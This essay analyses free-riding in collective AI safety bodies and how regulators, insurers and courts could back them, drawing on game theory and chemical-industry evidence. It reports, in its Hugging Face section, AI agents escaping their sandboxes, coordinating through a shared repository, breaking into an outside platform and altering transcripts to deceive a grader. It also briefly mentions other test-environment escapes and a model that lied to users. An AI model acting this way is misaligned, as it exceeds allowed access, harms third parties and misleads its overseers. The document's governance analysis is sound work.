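# Free-riding in collective AI safety governance, and how regulators, insurers and courts can back an industry's judgements

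## Collective safety bodies and what an outside backstop adds

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each mostly decides for itself whether its next model is safe to release. A collective safety body is an organisation through which these competitors set safety standards and assess one another, or appoint others to do so. Three of these developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning one, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

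Collective safety bodies in other industries have a well-known problem with free-riding. A company benefits when its rivals are careful, whether or not it is careful itself, and care costs money, so it has a reason to let the others pay. If enough members reason that way, a voluntary body can have good standards and still do little to improve safety. One proposed remedy is for regulators, insurers and courts to attach consequences to the body's findings.

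### Why competitors might judge safety together

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that developers run most of the tests on their own models. Outsiders could do the job but often know less. People in the industry doubt that the US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the expertise or the money to examine the newest systems properly, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Engineers at rival companies have the expertise and no stake in the product's release, though they may well benefit if it is delayed.

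Cooperation also saves effort. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could lower the risk of catastrophe in an industry where competition tends to raise it, but that fear of antitrust law may keep developers from cooperating.

Another reason is that frontier developers build their models in broadly similar ways, so a failure at one company is evidence about the others and can serve as a warning to them. An example occurred in the summer of 2026.

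### The Hugging Face incident and the call to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents working on the tasks began to communicate through a software repository shared by their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, because they believed it held some of the answers. They then tried to trick the automated grader by altering the transcripts of their actions.

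The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presented this as a worry rather than a calculated estimate. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

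Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, and this is the essay's most important point for a collective body. Similar but milder events had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wants every frontier developer to act as if this incident had been its own.

His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could report incidents and check whether the company follows its stated practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would need government support to be lawful. Finally, democratic governments would seek some coordination with authoritarian ones. By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to make a model safe and that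 third parties confirm it, not that training halts.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei called regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that are unwilling to cooperate, in a passage quoted by The American Conservative. But he also wrote that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was outlining legislation to cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier as a whole.

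### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on frontier model safety and common standards. The planned SAFA would have more power to act than the Forum, and perhaps a direct role in testing.

Much of the design goes back to a July 2026 proposal by Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August and is now its chair. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes an American standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model above them would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether it was openly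 released, while start-up and university models below the thresholds would be exempt.

Under Hassabis's scheme, developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

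The federal part of this effort failed over the summer. The fullest account is Li (李), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Li reports that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government got further involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is compatible with Li's account.

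OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December there was no public sign that SAFA had opened. Outsiders know about its design only from unnamed people close to the plan, and the design may change.

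On that evidence SAFA would do four things, which Li lists:

- support testing of models by third parties before deployment;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- set the qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself, how SAFA would divide that work with CAISI, or who its members would be. It did not expect to assess Meta and many developers of open models in the first round, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models crossed a threshold that SAFA would set. Some people in the industry fear that this threshold could become a barrier to newcomers. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the body would have. The founders have copied FINRA's form but left out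 the federal agency that oversees FINRA. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was unimpressed, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation.

A parallel effort has the government's approval but is even less collective. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his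 ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also meet regularly to develop common practices. But they have no common auditor and no single method of testing, so nobody can tell a signatory, on behalf of the rest, that its model is not ready.

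### Sharing, setting standards and passing judgement

A collective body can share information among its members, set standards for them, or judge an individual member. These need very different amounts of enforcement power.

Sharing safety information mostly doesn't need outside enforcement. A developer that warns the others about a new kind of attack gives away little that it could have sold, and it gets warnings in return. If a member receives warnings but never shares its own, the others can stop warning it.

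Standards are also easy to agree on as long as nobody has to decide whether a particular company has met them. On 4 December, executives from six technology companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, came to Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". It is hard to imagine a company refusing to endorse that. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape a future system of regulation.

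A collective judgement is a finding about one member's practices or product, for example that a model is not safe to release. If the finding is that the model needs two more months of work, that company alone gives up two months of sales, and perhaps its lead, at the moment when it has most to lose, while its competitors carry on. It can comply, but it can also dispute the finding, release the model anyway, or resign from the body. If membership is voluntary, a company that defies the finding faces little more than some embarrassment.

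The boundary is less clear in practice. Incident reporting is a form of sharing, but someone may have to decide whether a member concealed an incident. Setting qualifications for auditors is a form of standard-setting, but the body may have to reject an auditor whom a member has already hired. Most of SAFA's reported functions would eventually require a judgement of this kind.

### What a backstop is

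An external backstop is an outside institution (a regulator, an insurer or a court) that attaches consequences to judgements made by the collective body. A regulator might keep a model off the market until the body withdraws its finding that the model is unsafe. An insurer might charge more for cover, or refuse it. A court hearing a claim for damages might ask why the company released a model that its peers had found unsafe. In ordinary regulation the government forms its own view of the product, but with a backstop it can rely on the industry's knowledge and supply only the enforcement, much as the licensing of nuclear plants backs up that industry's inspections of its own members.

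A little arithmetic shows what this adds. Let *C* be what it costs a member to obey a finding, and *B* what the member expects obedience to save it in accidents and lost customers. Left alone, it obeys when *B* is greater than *C*. Now let an outsider impose a penalty worth *S* on members that disobey, with probability *p*. The member obeys when

*B* + *pS* > *C*.

Where *B* is already close to *C*, a modest penalty is enough. Where the gap is wide, as it may be for a flagship model, even a ruinous penalty has little effect if *p* is close to zero because the outsider is unlikely to hear of the finding or act on it. The formula also has no term for whether the finding is correct, so a backstop gives a mistaken or self-serving judgement the same force as a sound one.

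In his essay, Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own staff, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Karpf is right about faults that a company would rather not fix, but a company may welcome hearing about a fault that it wants to fix anyway, even without the threat of penalties.

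### The argument for backstops

The case for backing an industry's judgements from outside rests on four premises:

1. Safety is partly a shared good. One developer's care also protects the public and the other developers, who do not pay for it.
2. A voluntary body cannot make its members pay for that shared part.
3. Regulators, insurers or courts can.
4. Their doing so costs less than the harm it prevents.

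ETV Bharat reports Zuckerberg's position that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. This in effect denies that the shared part of safety calls for joint action. Individual responsibility is not enough, because harm from a company's product can fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not taking part in OpenAI's test.

The best reply to the claim about voluntary bodies is Amodei's "race to the top". In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Reputation can evidently influence companies without any penalty. But Amodei is an interested party, his example concerns practices that help with hiring rather than the delay of a finished product, and he calls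 for legislation in the same essay.

Outsiders can do better only if they have the power, the information and the will. In the United States, the will is uneven. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the federal government has largely favoured voluntary safeguards, and bills in Congress to require audits and evaluations before release have not yet become law. Several states have set their own requirements.

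Critics on the left and right attack the premise about cost. The American Conservative predicts a cartel, with rules that only rich incumbents can afford to follow. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Such critics have less to fear from a body that cannot enforce its findings. Once a finding can keep a competitor's product off the market, it matters a good deal who makes the finding and who pays them. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

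## Why a developer may leave safety to its rivals

Free-riding means enjoying a benefit that others provide without contributing one's own share. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why it is so common. Some goods reach every member of a group, whether or not they contributed. For example, a wage rise won by a strike also goes to workers who did not strike. A self-interested member weighs the burden of contributing against its own share of the benefit and ignores everyone else's.

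Suppose a contribution costs *c* and is worth *v* to each of *n* members. If *c* is less than *v*, a member contributes without prompting. If *c* is more than *nv*, the group is better off without the contribution. Free-riding is a problem when *v* < *c* < *nv*, because the contribution is then worth making for the group but not for any one member.

Olson concluded that small groups usually serve their common interests better than large ones, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Large groups need selective incentives, his term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Backing from regulators, insurers or courts is an incentive of this kind.

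### A worked example

Among frontier developers, the shared good is the absence of a serious accident. A developer that looks only at its own accounts takes a precaution when

*d* × *L* / *n* + *q* × *s* ≥ *c*.

Here *d* is how much the precaution reduces the probability of an accident, *L* is the industry's loss if one happens, *n* is the number of firms that share the loss equally, *q* is the chance that someone detects a missing precaution, *s* is the sanction and *c* is the precaution's cost. This is the earlier condition for obeying a finding, with the firm's own benefit written as its share of the expected loss that the precaution prevents.

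In an invented example, an accident would cost five firms $20 billion each, and each firm can cut the risk by 1 percentage point for $300 million. One firm's precaution would reduce the industry's expected losses by $1 billion but the firm's own by only $200 million, so without a sanction it declines. If all five took the precaution, and the cuts in risk added up, each would spend $300 million to reduce its expected losses by $1 billion, a net gain of $700 million.

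The table gives one firm's net gain in millions of dollars, compared with a world in which nobody takes the precaution.

| Rivals taking the precaution | The firm takes it | The firm declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 |
| 4 | 700 | 800 |

In every row, a developer is $100 million better off if it declines, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. To close that gap, the chance of detection (*q*) multiplied by the sanction (*s*) has to reach $100 million. A sanction of $200 million is enough if the chance of detection is one in two, but if the chance is one in ten, the sanction has to be $1 billion.

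Detection is unreliable when testing is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, a first for a major model according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The decision shows that a developer can lower the chance of detection, *q*, whenever it likes, though it isn't evidence that the model was unsafe.

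The result also depends on how the loss is divided. If three firms shared it equally, each would save $333 million and take the precaution unprompted. If one of five firms bore 40 per cent of the loss and the other four bore 15 per cent each, the largest bearer would save $400 million and pay for the precaution. The others would save $150 million each and leave it to that firm. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. SAFA has only three founders, which helps, but developers outside it could still cause the accident.

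### Harm to outsiders

So far the industry has borne the whole loss. Now suppose the same accident also does $50 billion of harm to outsiders, who cannot recover their losses. Cutting the risk by 1 percentage point is then worth $1.5 billion to society but still only $1 billion to the industry. A precaution that achieves this cut for $1.2 billion would benefit society, but even a fully cooperative industry would refuse it because the five firms together would lose $200 million.

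Harm that falls on people outside the group that causes it is an externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens whose possible brake fault put pedestrians at risk as well as the buyers. Software that courts use to assess defendants before trial is similar, because the court is the customer but the defendant suffers from the errors.

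Externalities limit what a backstop can do. A regulator or insurer that enforces only what the industry has already decided can stop free-riding, but this industry would never decide to require the $1.2 billion precaution. Either the firms have to pay for outsiders' losses, through damages or a tax, or a government has to set the standard itself. If the firms had to pay for the extra $50 billion, *L* would rise to $150 billion and a cooperative industry would take the precaution. Each firm would still save only $300 million by taking it, so the sanction would still be needed.

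### Races, stag hunts and honest mistakes

Developers can also fail to be careful for reasons that have little to do with free-riding, and these call for other remedies.

One reason is the race for market share. A developer may be willing to pay for its own testing but fear that rivals will take its customers while it tests. Askell and her co-authors describe how one company cuts its safety work to move faster, and the others see their expected place in the race fall and cut theirs too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, with riskier products. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers also fear that slowing alone would hand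 the lead to China.

The remedy for a race is for every firm to delay at once. Suppose that $200 million of the $300 million precaution is business lost to faster rivals. If all five firms delay together, none loses business to the others, and the cost to each falls to $100 million, which is less than the $200 million the precaution saves the firm itself. The agreement still needs enforcing, because a firm that broke it could take customers from the four that were still delaying. This reasoning assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that it may not be, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios.

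In a stag hunt, each firm will cooperate if it is sure that the others will. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose the five precautions work only as a set, perhaps because thieves who want a dangerous model need just one badly guarded developer. If all five firms pay $300 million each, each saves $1 billion. If one declines, the other four have wasted their money. A firm should therefore pay if it thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance that all the others will. Good evidence that its rivals have paid would be enough to persuade it, without any threat of punishment, and a voluntary body could supply that evidence by publishing honest audits.

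The unilateralist's curse can affect even developers who care only about the public good. When several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, and each judges the risk imperfectly, the one who most underestimates it decides for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the curse, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies it to frontier AI. Trout imagines a founder who is convinced of having solved how to align superhuman AI, dismisses the few outsiders who know anything about the work, and releases the system.

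The unilateralist's curse gets worse as the number of developers grows. Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If release required a majority of the five, the chance would fall below 1 per cent. A fine may not deter a founder who sincerely expects the model to save millions of lives, so the better remedy is to pool information and give the group a say before release. But developers with such similar models probably share some blind spots. To the extent that they make the same mistakes, the curse is weaker and a vote helps less.

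### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and her co-authors, all at OpenAI when they wrote, analyse a game between two companies. Each can cooperate, by keeping its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, or defect. A company cooperates when that has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the other is to do the same. They draw five factors from this that favour cooperation:

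- *High trust*: each company is confident that the other will cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: both gain a lot if both cooperate.
- *Low exposure*: a careful company loses little if its rival turns out to be careless.
- *Low advantage*: a careless company gains little from its rival's care.
- *Shared downside*: both do badly if both are careless.

Sanctions work mainly by reducing the advantage a developer gains from being careless. That advantage is greater in a close race, because saving a few weeks on testing can change which developer leads.

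Trust between rivals makes no difference in the five-firm table, since declining pays $100 million more whatever a firm expects the others to do. Trust does matter in a stag hunt, and when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company that cheats can then expect retaliation. Real developers do have repeated dealings, so Askell and her co-authors think that a one-off game makes the problem look harder than it is. They also point out that very rapid progress would make development more like a one-off game. If AI is now speeding up the building of its successors, as Amodei believes, developers have less reason to count on future dealings.

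### What developers share

The worked example assumes that one firm's accident costs every firm money. The main reason to expect this is that firms in an industry share a public reputation, which one member's accident can damage for all. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI and favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, gives the fullest account. Customers often know more about an industry's reputation than about the safety of a particular product, so a firm that skimps on precautions can benefit from its competitors' higher standards. He thinks consumers can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well, but that a business putting AI into many of its operations will find it much harder to work out what might go wrong.

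Trout's main evidence about rare disasters comes from nuclear power, where American operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and such accidents strengthened anti-nuclear movements as far away as Germany and Switzerland. Trout expects that an AI disaster could likewise shrink the whole industry and deprive consumers of a generation of benefits.

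The summer and autumn of 2026 provided a mild test, in which the political consequences of the Hugging Face incident spread across the industry. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped their test environments, and that California's governor ordered faster independent oversight of AI companies in general.

It is less clear that commercial losses would spread in the same way, because customers who leave one developer may go to another. Amodei told a conference in September that it is "very tempting to attack your competitor and say these guys are unsafe" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If an accident cost the responsible firm its $20 billion share and another $15 billion in business that moved to rivals, the $300 million precaution would save it $350 million,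 so the firm would gain by taking it. Trout cites models in which customers switch so readily that firms take more care than is efficient. The case for worrying about free-riding therefore depends heavily on the guess that a large AI accident would do more to drive customers away from AI, or bring restrictions on all of it, than to move customers between developers.

Rivals also benefit from the safety research a company pays for, because they can copy the findings at little cost. Trout accepts that companies have good reason to refine methods that improve their current products, but he suspects that they spend too little on exploratory work, such as entirely new ways of building AI that would be safe by design. Public grants or joint funding would address this more directly than a penalty.

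Amodei treats the same copying as a benefit. Part of his "race to the top" is that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. The two views are compatible, because copying makes a technique more useful to the public but reduces the competitive advantage of the company that paid for it.

### Do customers already reward safety?

Mark Zuckerberg argues that developers already have commercial reasons to make their AI safe. In a post on 15 September, he said that people will not want agents that are misaligned with them, which gives developers "a strong natural incentive" to fix the problem. He gave the example of Muse, an AI agent that Meta had delayed over security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. He also argued that a developer whose model did harm would face significant liability, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will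 fall behind", according to Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. Later that month he told NBC News that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had found that the model was good at lying to users. OpenAI did this without needing a collective body to tell it to.

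Trout's analysis helps show the limits of this argument. He sorts accidents by whether the victims are customers, and by whether the harm is small and frequent or large and rare. Where a fault often annoys customers, safety is part of the product's quality, so competition gives developers a reason to invest in it. For example, a developer that stopped its models from stating falsehoods as fact would win a lot of business. Poor security in a shopping agent and lying to users are largely faults of this kind, though OpenAI was also worried about unauthorised behaviour, which can hurt people who aren't customers.

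A developer can neglect the risk of rare catastrophes for years without its customers noticing, and the victims may not be customers at all. In December 2025, Trout gave the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The Hugging Face incident the following July was similar, though far less damaging. Customers could not have prevented it by refusing to use the model, because it had not been released.

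Trout also offers some evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks. He cites press reports that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The press reports are stronger evidence, since the survey measures opinion rather than spending. The reports and the survey both predate the events of 2026.

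Meta's history is awkward for Zuckerberg's argument. In August the company agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed its social media to addict children and had misled consumers about the harm. If the states were right, customer demand rewarded the harmful design for years. The settlement supports his point about liability, which can make a company pay for harm that customers overlook. But it came late, and damages deter less when they exceed what a company could pay.

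Amodei also relies on market forces. He says that customers and the media, like recruits, sometimes reward responsible practices, but he concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

### What models of binding commitments show

Developers could also voluntarily commit to safety. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model of two firms racing for a large prize. At each step, a firm either pays for precautions or skips them and moves *v* times as fast. If the winner skipped precautions, it suffers a disaster with probability *r* and loses everything. Over time, firms copy whichever strategy has earned more.

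Two careless firms reach the prize *v* times sooner than two careful ones, so they do better as a pair when *v*(1 − *r*) > 1, or *r* is below 1 − 1/*v*. But a careless firm racing a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness keeps winning until *r* reaches 1 − 1/(3*v*). If careless firms move one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. When *r* is between these thresholds, both firms would be better off if both were careful, but they still drift into carelessness.

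Han and colleagues then let the firms pledge to be safe, which binds them only if both accept. If a firm breaks the pledge, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that punishes also loses some speed itself. A firm that refuses to sign is not punished for carelessness. In the zone between the thresholds, enforceable pledges made carelessness rarer than punishment without pledges did. Where the risk was lower, pledges let firms go fast, whereas punishing every careless firm held back development that is beneficial in the model.

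The pledges worked less well when punishment was weak. Some firms signed and then cheated if punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Punishment between rivals also encourages another kind of free-riding, in which a firm keeps its own pledge but leaves others to punish those who don't. An outside institution avoids this because no competitor has to enforce the pledges.

These results support backstops only as far as the model resembles the AI industry, and it differs in some ways. The model has only two firms. In an earlier version with more, the range of conditions in which firms choose safety unaided disappeared as the number of firms grew, which suggests that the two-firm version is too optimistic. In the model, cheats are caught and slowed during the race, when it hurts them most, while a real regulator might act a year after the release. A disaster also harms only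 the careless winner, not its rivals or the public, so the model describes a race for market share and leaves out both shared reputation and externalities. This is why a disaster risk of up to one in three can be worth running in the model. If it included harm to outsiders, the freedom to stay out of the pledge would look much less attractive.

OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement, similar to such a pledge, to stress-test each other's models. The terms that Fladgate lists give each company access to the other's models and bar it from keeping the other's data, but they include no penalty for a developer whose model does badly. They also cover only commercially available models, so they would not have applied to the model that broke into Hugging Face.

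## How voluntary safety programmes have performed in chemicals and AI

The case for having regulators, insurers and courts back an industry's judgements depends on the claim that a voluntary body cannot make its members pay for the part of safety that benefits everyone. The best evidence comes from the American chemical industry, whose trade association has run a safety and pollution programme called Responsible Care since the late 1980s. Chemical plants must report their toxic emissions to the US government, so economists can compare members' emissions with those of other firms. AI companies have been making voluntary promises since 2023, but there is much less data on whether they keep them.

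### What a body can do by itself

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent to 14 per cent during the 1980s. Except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded by making Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices.

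King and Lenox describe several ways an association can influence its members without formal penalties. It can publish the names of those that fall short, or embarrass their chief executives in front of their peers at a private meeting. It can also teach members better methods, and may over time change what their managers regard as normal. The chemical association relied mostly on peer pressure. Under what one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach, members assessed their own progress once a year and moved at their own pace.

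Publicity works only if outsiders can find out what members do. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a campaign group phoned 192 participating facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after the association had introduced peer reviews, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

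The association's official policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. Expulsion takes away only the benefits that are limited to members, and Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, points out that firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits, such as the results of lobbying, without joining. If the members-only benefits were worth $5 million a year to a firm and following the codes would cost it $20 million, the firm would rather be expelled than comply. The association also has reasons not to expel a firm, since it would lose the firm's fees and any influence over it, and would draw public attention to a bad performer in an industry that the public already distrusts.

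### Why weak performers join

A programme that doesn't enforce its standards may also attract the wrong members. This problem is called adverse selection. The firms with the most to gain from joining are the least desirable members, and the programme cannot or does not keep them out. A firm with a poor record is more likely to face lawsuits, inspections and protests, so it benefits more from a badge of good conduct. Enforcing a demanding standard would make joining more expensive for such a firm than for a clean one, but without enforcement both can join while spending little.

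King and Lenox found this pattern in the 1990 membership. Firms were more likely to belong if their plants polluted more than others of the same size and type, or if they operated in dirtier branches of the industry. Larger firms and better-known firms also joined more often. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised it. Olson's argument would predict that large, well-known firms joined, because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

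King and Lenox acknowledge a weakness in the evidence of adverse selection. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, and so looked dirtier than they were. The problem also did not get noticeably worse over time, as it would have if clean firms had left to avoid being associated with dirty ones.

### Pollution and accidents under Responsible Care

King and Lenox tested whether the programme changed its members' behaviour by following 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members relative to comparable plants. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by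 about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most by directing outside pressure towards non-members.

When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the members' shortfall relative to comparable plants was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the programme had no benefit than that it did harm.

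A deeper difficulty is that members chose to join. If firms join because they find it hard to reduce pollution, their slow progress may have nothing to do with the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, a technique that uses a factor that affects a firm's decision to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. The factor here was the characteristics of the firm's other plants. For example, pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without directly changing that plant's emissions.

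Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, nearly four times the average yearly reduction across the sample. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another owned by the same firm. The size of the estimate is also uncertain. An earlier draft, with a smaller sample, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests, and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in a few. None of these results suggests that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

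The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that the programme did reduce accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents in which at least one person died or three went to hospital, a definition given in their slides on the research. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate dropped to 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15 per cent on the same baseline. Even on that smaller figure, the programme saved $180 million a year.

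The results for pollution and accidents probably differ because of who is harmed. An explosion kills a company's own workers and stops its production, so the company has good reason to use what it learns from other members about preventing one. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A voluntary body can evidently help its members do things that are already in their interest, but it is much more doubtful that it can get them to make sacrifices for the group. The pollution results suggest that Responsible Care could not.

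Even the effect on accidents may not have lasted. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents for 1995 to 2010. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and early members, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. If the programme was weak because nobody checked on members, the audits should have helped.

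Adding third-party certification to the chemical industry's voluntary programme made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after certification was introduced. Across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method on 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit, but a large one should have been visible.

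One reason may be that the auditors did not hold companies to any particular level of emissions. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, they certified a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting and pursuing environmental goals. In the terms of the earlier worked example, certification raised the chance of detecting bad procedures (*q*) but attached no sanction (*s*) to high pollution. Another reason may be that certification had less left to improve, because government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

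This matters for the White House accord and for SAFA, both of which rely on outside auditors. An auditor who confirms that a developer has a safety process and follows it may tell the public little about whether its models are safe.

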